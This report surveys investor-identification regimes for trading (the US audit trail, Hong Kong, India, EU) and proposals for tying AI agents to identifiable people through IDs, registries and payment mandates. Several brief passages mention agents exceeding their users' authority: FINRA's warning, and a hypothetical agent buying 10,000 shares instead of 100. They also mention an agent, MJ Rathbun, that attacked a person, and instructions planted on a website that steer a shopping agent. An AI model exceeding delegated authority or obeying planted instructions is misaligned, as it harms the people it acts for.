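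### Client numbers in Hong Kong and program numbers in India

Brokers in Hong Kong have had to identify the client on every stock exchange order since 20 March 2023. Each broker gives each client a code, the Broker-Client Assigned Number (BCAN), and attaches it to the client's orders. The broker separately sends the client's name and identity document details to a data repository run by the exchange, according to *Investor Identification and OTC Securities Transactions Reporting* by the Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong's market regulator.

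This makes it much quicker to get from an order to a name than in the US, where regulators must ask the broker. It also puts many investors' identity details in one repository, the kind of store the CAT has been getting rid of. Hong Kong brokers need their clients' consent to share the data. According to an SFC statement reposted by Caproasia, clients who refuse may sell the shares they already own but can't buy more.

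The SFC decided in June 2026 to extend the system to exchange-traded futures and options, and its *Investor Identification Regime for the exchange traded derivatives market* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2028 as the expected start. HKEX's *HKIDR-DM* (2026), from the company that owns the exchange, ties that date to the launch of a new trading platform, so the start could be delayed. The BCAN identifies only the client, so an order from a client's AI agent carries the same number as one the client typed.

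India's rules are newer and aimed at software that ordinary investors use. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued them in February 2025, to take effect that August. After brokers and software suppliers said they needed more time, SEBI (2025) postponed the start twice and then set deadlines for registering products and joining test sessions. From 5 January 2026, brokers that had missed the deadlines could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

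In India, an exchange must approve an algorithm before it trades and give it a number, the Algo-ID. Angel One's *SEBI Algo Trading Rules*, a guide by an Indian broker, says that every order an algorithm generates must carry this number. Orders already carried a code for the client, so an investigator can now see both whose account an order came from and which registered program produced it. Suppliers of trading software must also register with the exchanges. Strykex, one such supplier, describes the broker as responsible for the arrangement and outside suppliers as acting on the broker's behalf.

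The rules are lighter for people who send fewer than ten orders a second. Tradejini's *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You* mainly lists security measures for them, such as logging in with two-factor authentication, logging out daily and connecting from a fixed network address. Investors may use programs they wrote themselves and share them only with a spouse, dependent children or dependent parents. An AI agent managing one person's savings would rarely need to send ten orders a second, so most such agents would come under the lighter rules. Under those rules, the fixed address and the client code matter more for tracing than approval of the program does.

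### When an algorithm does something nobody intended

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer counted the shares it had already traded for a customer, so it kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

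Knight's identifier was on every order, so nobody needed an audit trail to trace them. Although nobody at Knight had wanted the orders, the SEC fined the company $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the market access rule. The SEC had to show only that the company's controls were inadequate, not that anyone intended the trades, and it charged no individual.

CME has used its supervision rule in the same way. National Law Review's *CME Group Warns Market Participants to Supervise Automated Trading Systems* reports that a trading firm paid a $125,000 fine after a programming error caused its system to send more than 27,000 resend requests in one day. A resend request asks the exchange to repeat earlier messages. It is an administrative message, so it needs no operator ID under CME's current rules. CME could still fine the firm, because the firm had a duty to supervise the system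 whether or not anyone named the person on shift.

European rules also assign responsibility in advance when more than one party is involved. An investment firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with the trading rules, and ESMA says no contract can transfer that responsibility to the supplier. The firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's permission. If a firm lets a client that is not an authorised investment firm send orders directly to a venue through its systems, the firm alone is responsible for the client's compliance.

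ESMA also expects firms to set limits that traders can't override. If an algorithm splits an order, the firm has to check the running total of the pieces as well as each piece. Checking the total could have stopped Knight's faulty function, whose individual orders were small.

The regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Person identified | Firm identified | Program identified | Who answers for a runaway algorithm |
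|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | The client, and any staff member named for the decision or execution | The venue member | Yes, if it belongs to the firm | The investment firm that uses the algorithm or gives a client direct access |
| CME futures | The individual or team on duty | The clearing member | No, only whether the order was automated | The firm that failed to supervise it |
| US shares | The customer, through the CAT | Every broker and exchange that handled the order | No | The broker whose controls failed |
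| Hong Kong | The client | The broker | No | Separate conduct rules decide |
| India | The client | The broker | Yes, by its Algo-ID | The broker, including for outside suppliers |

The last column covers duties under market rules. It doesn't show whether a customer can recover a loss from the broker or the software supplier.

### What regulators have said about AI agents that trade

In 2026 several US brokers began letting customers' AI agents trade. Public started on 31 March and Robinhood on 27 May, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood classifies the agents customers connect as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them.

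US regulators had already said that existing rules cover AI. FINRA's annual oversight report, FINRA (2025), included a chapter on generative AI for the first time. In January 2026 Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which listed the kinds of agents that brokers were exploring, including agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. He warned that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, and that long chains of reasoning can make its results hard to trace. The post created no new requirements but reminded brokers that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology they use. FINRA returned to the subject in its report for 2027 (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

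The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, took a similar position in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. His statement is clear enough for a broker that runs its own trading agent, but much less clear for Robinhood, which can argue that it has deployed nothing because its customers choose and connect the agents themselves.

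Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), raised this problem in a letter to Atkins in June 2026. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, including supervision and record-keeping. They also asked whether the SEC had required transaction logs or order-size limits, what liability AI developers bear, and when a developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They requested answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published any.

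ESMA's February 2026 briefing covers AI inside investment firms more than customers' own agents. ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6, the EU's standard on algorithmic trading, specifically addresses AI. Its non-binding guidance is that firms should cover AI in the yearly self-assessment RTS 6 requires and be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA also says that a firm executing orders from another market participant's algorithm is itself engaged in algorithmic trading, but its example involves two firms. It is uncertain whether a retail broker would take on the same duties because one customer had connected an agent.

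Suppose Elena asks her own AI agent to buy 100 shares and it buys 10,000. Every regime for shares would lead an investigator to her account. A US broker's checks might block the order as a probable mistake, but it could pass if Elena had enough money and often placed large orders. The European report and the Hong Kong tag would not show that an agent was involved. An Indian order might show this if the broker had tagged it as algorithmic.

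None of these records has a field for the company that developed the agent's underlying model. India's rules come closest, because they require suppliers of trading software to register with the exchange, but Elena's agent could run on a general-purpose model whose developer never meant to sell trading software.

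## What the US order trail has delivered, cost and given up

The CAT has been complete since July 2024, long enough to judge what mandatory tracing can achieve. It lets regulators connect accounts they would otherwise have treated as unrelated. But it has cost far more than the SEC expected, and it no longer holds the names of the people behind the orders.

### What regulators have done with it

FINRA carries out most of the surveillance that spans several US exchanges. Its corporate secretary described how it uses the order trail's data in a June letter to the SEC (Asquith, 2026). FINRA searches the data for spoofing, insider trading and front-running, in which someone trades ahead of a large order they know is coming. It also uses the data to check whether brokers got their customers a good price, and to decide which brokers to examine and what to ask them for.

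The clearest gain comes from the CCID, a code that identifies the same customer at every broker. Asquith describes cases in which someone traded improperly through accounts at different brokers, and only the CCID connected the accounts in the trail. In other cases, FINRA would have needed several rounds of requests to brokers to discover without the code that accounts were acting together. The code can also clear people, because trading that looks suspicious in one account may look ordinary beside the customer's other accounts. FINRA can then close the matter without contacting a broker. Asquith doesn't name or count any of these cases, so the letter is good evidence that the code works but not of how often investigations depend on it.

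The SEC has credited the CAT in at least one large named case. In December 2022 it charged Lawrence Billimek, who worked for a big asset manager, and Alan Williams, a day trader, over a front-running scheme that it said had made at least $47 million. Order records could show Williams repeatedly trading just before Billimek's employer did, but investigators needed other evidence to establish that Billimek had tipped him off.

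Regulators also wanted the CAT to help reconstruct events such as the 2010 flash crash. Its predecessor for shares, OATS, received no orders or trades directly from the exchanges and contained no options data. FINRA had to get each exchange's records under a separate agreement, then check and convert them before anyone could analyse them. With the CAT, this work is done in advance, so an investigator can get a day's linked orders in about a week. After the flash crash, it would have saved staff much of the time they spent assembling data on shares, but they would still have needed time to interpret the data.

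Before the system was finished, the SEC was also using CAT data to inform new rules and to study how well brokers execute orders, Commissioner Lizarraga (2023) said in *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model*. The brokers' association, SIFMA (2026), points to four proposals on share trading from late 2022 and early 2023 that relied heavily on the data. The exchanges and FINRA may use the data only for regulatory purposes. SIFMA thinks this would bar them from using it to write their own rules, but it knows of no such limit on the SEC.

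### Would it have caught Navinder Sarao sooner?

In April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash, US authorities announced charges that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, had helped to cause it. He had used a customised trading program to place large sell orders that moved away as the price approached, so they rarely traded but gave a false picture of supply. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

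Even if the CAT had been running in 2010, it would have contained none of the orders that got Sarao charged, because he traded futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the CAT covers only shares and options. The case is therefore a weaker argument for a full order trail than it looks, though a law firm's blog post on the CAT, Norris McLaughlin's *Who Pays and How Much?*, mentions in passing that the crash was "years later traced" to abusive trading in London.

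Sarao was not hard to identify either. The exchange's records already tied futures orders to accounts, and the exchange had questioned him about his orders before the crash. The authorities took years because they had to recognise the pattern and then show what he intended. The official report of September 2010 concentrated on a large sell order from an investment fund and did not mention spoofing. Some of the evidence of intent came from emails in which he asked programmers for a feature that would cancel his orders if the market came close to them. Order trails do not collect such emails. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

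A full trail would have helped more with share trading on the afternoon of the 2010 flash crash. The SEC said when it adopted Rule 613 that the records available in 2010 were not good enough to accurately reconstruct the lists of waiting orders at exchanges and private venues. The CAT could have supplied the necessary records within days. If Sarao had spoofed shares through several brokers, the CAT would also have helped, because a single customer code (CCID) should have connected his accounts. As a foreign customer, though, he might have received two codes if he had shown different identity documents. Investigators following a manipulator from futures into shares still have to combine the CAT with separate futures records.

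### Why it costs more than planned

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The first 2026 budget was about $156 million, according to the SEC's April 2026 review. By March the exchanges had cut that to about $147 million, still more than two and a half times the 2016 estimate.

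The main reason is volume. The plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion over a year of 252 trading days. The CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total was more than ten times what the planners expected.

The cost per record has probably fallen. The 2016 figures imply about $3.80 per million records, while dividing the first 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 budget and 2024 volume cover different years and the planners may have counted records differently, but it suggests that growth in trading messages more than offset the saving per record.

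Much of this growth came from computers updating prices. According to SEC staff, the median number of options quotes published per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Market makers post most of these quotes for their own accounts, so the extra records rarely help investigators identify another customer. AI agents could create a similar problem, since an agent may make hundreds of routine look-ups for every payment or email that might matter to an investigator.

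Trading volume explains only part of the cost, because the budget fell by about $100 million in a single year when trading was still growing. Asquith reports that average daily trades in US shares rose by more than 38% in 2025, to a record 112 million. The savings came after the SEC relaxed its requirements on how fast the CAT must process data, how readily regulators can access the data and how long the CAT must keep it. Some of the original cost therefore paid for speed and convenience for regulators, who had little reason to economise.

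SIFMA blames this on how the exchanges and the SEC divided control. The SEC set the requirements and benefited most from the data, but paid nothing. The exchanges and FINRA made the decisions but were slow to act, and in May 2020 the SEC set deadlines backed by financial penalties. SIFMA says the rush to meet them between 2020 and 2024 left little room to control costs. The exchanges complain that SEC staff kept adding work through their interpretations of the rule. In 2026 the exchanges wrote a spending cap into the plan to limit this.

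The voting rules made matters worse. By June 2026 the CAT's governing committee had 28 votes, one for each exchange and one for FINRA, and major decisions needed 19. Exchanges with the same owner usually vote together, so two such groups could block a decision. FINRA has only one vote, although it oversees the brokers who handle the more than 40% of US share trading that happens off exchanges.

The exchanges considered dropping the CCID to save money. Brokers' groups opposed this, although they had complained about the CAT's cost for years. The Financial Information Forum said the change would remove the system's "core function". Without the CCID, regulators could no longer connect one person's accounts at different brokers.

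### Who pays, and the court ruling on funding

The exchanges and FINRA paid the full cost from 2012 until a fee system was ready, as CAT NMS Plan's *How is the cost of the CAT being funded?* explains. They covered it by lending $915 million to the company that owns the CAT, and expected to recover much of the money from brokers. The SEC approved a fee system in September 2023, and the first fees applied to trades in September 2024.

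Under that system, brokers were to pay two thirds of the cost, and the exchanges and FINRA the rest. SIFMA says brokers actually bear 80% or more, because their fees also fund FINRA. Brokers can pass the cost on, so investors pay some of it. The fees depend on the number of shares traded, but the costs come largely from messages, so a firm that posts and cancels a million quotes for every trade adds far more to the bill than its fees cover.

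Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, challenged the fees in court. In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit threw out the order approving them. SIFMA says the court objected to letting the exchanges pass their own third on to brokers. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court delayed the effect of its ruling so that the SEC could do an economic analysis.

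The CAT has continued since the decision, although *Cat on life support after appeals court ruling*, in the trade magazine Risk, suggested the decision might end it. Fee collection stopped for a time, and the exchanges filed a new version of the fee system, which the SEC approved in March 2026 for two years. Billing of brokers resumed with trades made in May. SIFMA considers the new system essentially the same as the old one and says it even lets the exchanges pass on all of the cost. The American Securities Association has gone back to the 11th Circuit to challenge it.

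The July 2025 ruling settled how the SEC may charge for a trail. It left open whether the government may require one at all.

### How the names came out

The 2016 plan called for the CAT to hold enough personal data for regulators to identify every customer without asking a broker. The SEC then removed that data in stages.

| SEC order | What the CAT could stop collecting |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' social security and taxpayer numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers |
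| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of US individuals |
| January 2026 | The same details for foreign individuals, and identifying details of companies and authorised traders, including employer identification numbers. The order also made the earlier exemptions permanent and allowed the deletion of old data |

The 2020 order addressed the fear that thieves would steal social security numbers, but names and addresses remained, and debate turned to whether the government should have them. In 2024 a group of investors brought a class action, now called *Davidson v. Atkins*, in a federal court in Texas. They argue, among other things, that collecting the trading records of people who aren't suspected of wrongdoing is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. They also challenge the SEC's authority to make the exchanges run the system.

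In January 2025, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, called for the CAT to stop collecting personal information on retail investors. FINRA relies heavily on the CAT for its own surveillance, which made it harder to dismiss his proposal as an attempt to weaken enforcement. The SEC granted the second exemption less than a month later. The Texas case has been on hold, and in February 2026 the judge agreed to the SEC's request to extend the pause until 15 July. The database has therefore changed because of the Fourth Amendment argument, although no court has ruled on it.

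### Whether the trail needs names

The case for keeping names dates from 2012, when the SEC listed missing customer identities among the older trails' shortcomings. With names in the database, an analyst could trace a suspicious order to a person in one search, or start from a tip about a named person and look up all that person's trades, at any broker. The SEC could also have retired the electronic blue sheets, which regulators still need partly because the CAT no longer has the personal data.

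Opponents say that a single store of names and trading records is too attractive a target. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, has called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposes people to foreign hackers and warrantless surveillance (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened calls to remove retail investors' identifiers.

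Outside requests for CAT data are a risk, as is theft. Asquith notes that any exchange, as well as FINRA, may receive requests from other government bodies or from people involved in private lawsuits. The exchanges have usually consulted SEC staff about these requests, but each exchange faces the problem separately. Once a database can show what any named person traded on any day, people will want to use it in divorces and tax disputes as well as in market manipulation cases.

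On the evidence so far, opponents of storing names have the better argument. The successes that FINRA describes came from knowing that two accounts belonged to the same customer, and the CCID shows this without a name. Regulators need the name only after they have found something suspicious, and they can get it from the broker. This takes longer because they now ask for names by hand, and they can no longer start from a named suspect.

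The automated request system that brokers' groups and FINRA support would recover some of that time. SIFMA would send the requests through the CAT, but Asquith argues for a separate system, so that names and trades are linked only in specific investigations. Separation gives better protection, because someone who broke into one system would not automatically have access to the other. SIFMA also urges the SEC to carry out several measures from a 2020 proposal on data security.

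Removing the names has not made the data anonymous. Each person keeps the same CCID for years, so somebody who already knows a few of that person's trades might recognise the rest. Replacing names with codes also only partly addresses the objection of people who don't want the government watching lawful trading at all.

### The plan to put the SEC in charge

In April 2026 the SEC opened a review of the whole system by issuing a concept release, which the agency uses to seek views before it proposes a rule. The release, *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), covers topics including funding, governance, cybersecurity and the balance between privacy and regulatory need.

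The SEC received hundreds of comments. FINRA and SIFMA, which often disagree about how much brokers should report, both wanted the SEC to run the CAT and pay for it. SIFMA recommended that the SEC take over funding immediately and control later, with a published timetable so that a change of leadership could not quietly stop the process. Asquith wanted a quicker break with the joint plan and asked the SEC to help the exchanges and FINRA recover the brokers' share of what they had spent. Citadel and several exchange companies also supported funding by Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Nasdaq and Cboe, two of the largest exchange groups, asked for equal access to the data.

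In August the SEC's chairman told the exchanges that he had instructed staff to draft a rule along these lines (Atkins 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). He expected the change to take until late 2027.

The SEC's proposal, published on 20 November 2026, would rescind Rule 613, the rule behind the CAT, and replace it with a new Rule 17a-26. Exchanges, FINRA and brokers would have to report substantially the same information as now, either to the SEC or to a body it chooses, as Randall explains. The SEC would own the system, and Congress would fund it.

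| Part of the system | What would happen under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Order reports from brokers and exchanges | They would continue with substantially the same contents |
| Clocks | Most would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports within one second |
| Joint plan and its committee | The exchanges would no longer have to run the system together |
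| Fees | Money from Congress would replace the present charges |
| Names and addresses | They would stay with brokers, unless the SEC separately reversed its January order |

Firms would also have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years. Order tracing would therefore change little, and Elena's order would still produce the same chain of reports, ending at the same code. Atkins's August instructions were to keep the current infrastructure and reporting manuals, and Legis1 reports that SIFMA suggested leaving FINRA CAT in charge of daily operations.

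Randall writes that the SEC is moving to cut annual costs by more than $100 million. Cuts on that scale were already made between the 2025 and 2026 budgets, and cutting as much again from a budget of $147 million would be hard. The more likely benefit is that the agency deciding what to collect would have to justify the expense to Congress.

Investors might not notice much difference in what they pay. The SEC already recovers its budget through the Section 31 fee, a small fee on sales of securities that exchanges and FINRA pay and usually pass on. FINRA wants the same fee to cover the CAT's costs. Funding by Congress also creates a new risk, because a Congress that opposed the trail could underfund it without repealing the rule.

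Most of the industry supports the proposal. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports SIFMA's support, and the American Securities Association, the CAT's fiercest critic, also welcomed it. The proposal may still strengthen the constitutional objection, because the government would own the database. At present, a company owned by the exchanges and FINRA holds the records, and the SEC has access to them. Comments are open until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not set a date for a final rule.

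Changing the owner would not by itself extend the trail to trades it doesn't already cover. Some firms want to offer tokenised shares, which are digital tokens that represent shares and can be traded on a blockchain. If the SEC allows people to trade them without a broker or a registered exchange, nobody will have to report those trades unless the SEC also writes a rule requiring it. SIFMA warns that regulators would then have a detailed record of only part of the market, and traders who wanted to avoid being recorded would know to trade in the rest.

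## Tying an agent to an identified person

A broker checks a customer's identity before the first order, so the customer's orders can be traced to a person. Anyone can start an AI agent without such a check. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues, describes the missing step, identity binding, as authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link can be useful even if that person or company is not fully responsible for what the agent does, and it need not make the name public.

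### Software, running copy, deployer and principal

"Whose agent is this?" has several correct answers, because an investigator can identify an agent at different levels.

| Level | Answer in Dana's case | Who most needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The agent product and the model behind it | A supplier or regulator looking for a fault that affects many customers |
| Running copy | The one sub-agent that wrote to the customer | An investigator who has to find the right log |
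| Deployer | Dana's employer | A victim who wants the agent stopped or the money back |
| Principal | Dana, and her employer through her | An investigator asking who wanted what |

Engineers often fail to distinguish the first two levels. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion of this at a San Francisco meeting of the IETF, which writes internet standards. She points out that knowing which software is making a request is very little help in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission.

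The customer who paid the forged invoice needs a deployer to complain to, but doesn't need Dana's name straight away. An investigator must be able to trace Dana through that deployer. If the deployer is a hobbyist, though, naming the deployer to a victim reveals a private person's name, so several of the schemes below keep the name with a third party.

### Accounts at model providers and cloud hosts

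The most common link between an agent and a person is an ordinary customer account. A model provider or cloud host typically takes an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and issues an API key, a secret code that software sends with each request. The company can look up the account holder, and the police can demand the name with a court order. The card is often the best lead because a bank has checked the cardholder's identity, while the provider may have confirmed only that the card works.

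Some providers check their customers' identities more thoroughly than others. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document from one person before they could use its most advanced models through its API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later.

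An account with a model provider usually identifies only the agent's deployer, but OpenAI and Anthropic let business customers attach a code for the end user to each request. If an employer did this, the provider could report that user 4417 had made suspicious requests, and the employer could look up who that was.

This link fails when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because there is no provider to ask. It weakens when a company resells access, since the provider then knows only the reseller, or when a customer switches between providers, as the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, did. A stolen or bought identity will also pass many checks.

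### An ID for each running copy

An account covers everything a customer runs, so it can't single out one agent among dozens. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an ID for each running copy of a system, or instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The deployer would issue the ID, which would combine a code for the system with a code for the instance. The ID could also link to a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started this instance or were started by it.

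The ID would not normally contain the user's name, but the deployer could match it to a customer account. Chan and colleagues think that user details may belong in an ID only in high-stakes settings, and that perhaps only government authorities should be able to read them.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to make the calls, and the agent starts sub-agents at several different deployers. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and trace the sub-agents back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing network addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time.

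An ID is poor evidence if people can fake it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, but ordinary web encryption prevents this. An attacker could also forge an ID in a deployer's name. A digital signature prevents that, because only the holder of a private key can make the signature, while anyone can check it with the matching public key. Finally, an attacker could attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. Preventing this requires tying the ID to each thing the agent sends, as the C2PA standard ties information about a photograph's origin to the photograph. If these defences fail, IDs could lead to false accusations against innocent users, who may lack the expertise to show that the system was wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive.

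The scheme also assumes a deployer that runs agents for other people. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. Let's Encrypt checks that the applicant controls the web address but does not ask who they are. An ID issued this way for MJ Rathbun would have let Shambaugh recognise the same agent on other sites, but not find out who ran it.

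*MAGIQ* (2026) ties the agent more tightly to its user. The user names the agent, and that name becomes part of an ID that starts with the username. The user then signs the agent's public key together with its device and network address, and a registry verifies and stores the entry. An investigator can then be confident which username an agent belongs to, but can identify the person only if someone has checked who is behind that username.

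### Registries of agents

A registry checks the responsible person's identity at sign-up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes between identifiers that establish only that an AI agent was involved and registration that also names the legal person answerable for it. It proposes that this person sign documents defining the agent's authority, and that deployers get legal protections in return for registering. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents do business through special legal entities called A-corps. A national registry would record who owns each A-corp and the public keys of those who manage it, so another business could check an agent's signature in milliseconds. An owner could still hide behind a shell company unless the registry required the name of a human at the end of the chain of ownership.

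Estonia is the furthest along in turning such an idea into law. Every resident already has a personal code that public registers and banks use to identify them. Residents can also formally authorise each other to act on their behalf. For example, an accountant files a company's tax return under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her. But an agent doing the same job today appears to be its owner. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes a plan to give a person a second code for their software to use, in the same format but probably starting with 9. The code would be kept in a separate register and linked to its owner, who could attach limited permissions to it. The Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* gives examples such as letting an agent view data but not change it, or pay only up to a set amount.

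By October, Estonia had narrowed its plan so that only individuals will be able to register at first, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Authorities will be able to check on whose behalf an agent is acting. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that a code alone does not make an agent secure, and that the agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents as reliably as a person with an Estonian ID card. Otherwise, anyone who took over a weakly protected agent could use all the powers its owner had given it, and the actions would be traced to the owner. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the codes are meant to help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their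 name, and don't give agents identities of their own.

China has built a registry that hides the name of the person responsible for an agent even from the registry's operator. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The paper was written by people at organisations involved in the system. It predates the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it reports no results from real use.

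Suppose Lin wants to register an agent. She opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the national planning agency, which redirects her to the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry checks her face and identity, then sends the SIC a reference number but not her name. The SIC issues a credential linking Lin's anonymous account to the agent's public key. When a service demands proof, the agent uses the credential to show that a verified person stands behind it, and the service keeps a record. If R is the reference number, the two halves of the link are:

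SIC: agent → R

Ministry: R → Lin

To trace the agent, a legal authority has to compel the SIC to hand over R, then compel the ministry to identify whose number it is. This resembles the US order trail, in which regulators hold a code and brokers hold the name, except that in China the state holds both. He and colleagues acknowledge that a government able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, because the barrier between them is organisational rather than cryptographic.

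The paper also identifies some practical weaknesses. A sub-agent that uses the same connecting software as its parent also uses its parent's key, so the record can't show which of them acted. Lin has to prove her identity only once, however many agents she adds, which makes it easier for her to act as a front for someone else. Because R stays the same, the SIC can link all her agents to one another without knowing her name.

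### Proof that some person exists

A service that only wants to stop one person from posing as a thousand customers doesn't need anyone's name. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this purpose in 2024. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without showing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same person. The best-known system of this kind, World ID, checks for uniqueness by scanning irises.

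If people could lend a personhood credential to an agent, a website could limit each person to a few agents, or ban someone whose agent misbehaved. But neither the website nor the issuer could look up the person's name, because the cryptography is designed to prevent it. Chan and colleagues also note that proof of personhood doesn't show which AI system is acting. A personhood credential might have let GitHub block every future account run by MJ Rathbun's operator, but Shambaugh could not have used it to find out who to sue. People can also sell their credentials or lend them to others, and a website can't easily detect this.

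### What a signed payment mandate proves

Payments offer a better starting point, because banks and card companies have usually checked their customers' identities already. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a buyer has authorised.

Suppose Omar asks a shopping agent to buy an electric coffee grinder if the price falls to £150 this week. He won't be there when the agent buys it. Under the first published version of AP2, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

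| Step | What happens | Evidence the merchant can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Omar sets the limits | His phone displays the agent's summary of the task. He approves it with his fingerprint, and the phone signs an intent mandate: an electric coffee grinder, £150 at most, valid until Sunday | Omar's signed limits |
| The agent finds an offer | The merchant signs a cart listing the model, a price of £142 and the delivery terms | Its own signed offer |
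| The agent accepts | It checks the cart against the limits and presents the intent mandate | The mandate and the matching cart |
| The bank approves | A payment mandate tells the card network and Omar's bank that an agent made the purchase while he was absent | The bank's approval |

If Omar later denies ordering anything, the merchant can prove that those limits were signed with a key registered to him before the sale, have not been changed since, and covered the grinder. The evidence is stronger if Omar is present, because he then signs the finished cart, with the exact product and price. The merchant may see only a delivery address and a substitute for the card number, but Omar's bank knows who he is.

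The merchant can't prove that Omar himself unlocked the phone. A valid mandate also doesn't show that he got what he wanted. If he wanted a grinder for espresso and the agent's summary left that out, a £142 grinder unsuitable for espresso would still satisfy the mandate. Instructions planted on a dishonest website could also steer the agent to an overpriced model under £150, and every signature would still be valid. The mandate helps establish what Omar authorised, but the merchant, the bank and the company behind the agent could still argue about who bears the loss.

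The card networks' schemes focus more on identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, approved agents sign their requests so that merchants can tell them apart from malicious bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and replaces the buyer's card number with a token that only a particular agent can use.

All these schemes protect sellers from buyers who deny a purchase, and buyers from agents that overspend. They would not have helped the customer who received the forged invoice, because a mandate would have shown that the customer agreed to pay, which nobody disputes, but not who wrote the email. The most useful identity check in that case is probably the one the receiving bank made when someone opened the account named on the invoice.

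### Adoption and legal duties in late 2026

Few organisations have even given their agents separate identities. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards and research, cites figures showing that 21.9% have done so and 45.6% run agents on shared keys. Baron's survey found a higher share with separate identities, but neither source reports how many of those identities can be traced to a named person. The review also cites an analysis of 27 million software identities inside companies, which found 144 for every human identity, so linking each to a person would take a lot of work.

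No jurisdiction discussed here has a general requirement to register AI agents. India's rule that exchanges must approve and number trading algorithms comes closest, but it covers only one industry. Registration in China is voluntary, according to He and colleagues, but services can refuse agents that lack a credential, so the pressure to register will grow if many services do so. Estonia's cabinet approved its bill on 12 November (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026), but the bill would allow people to register an agent code, not require them to. The Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости reports that critics have called the plan a publicity stunt (*Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026).

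In June, US Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill that would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents and require agents to act in their users' interests (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*).

Labelling rules are more common than registration rules, but less useful for tracing. The EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that deal directly with people to ensure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who is notified may still not know which system they are dealing with. The notice doesn't have to name the deployer or the principal either.

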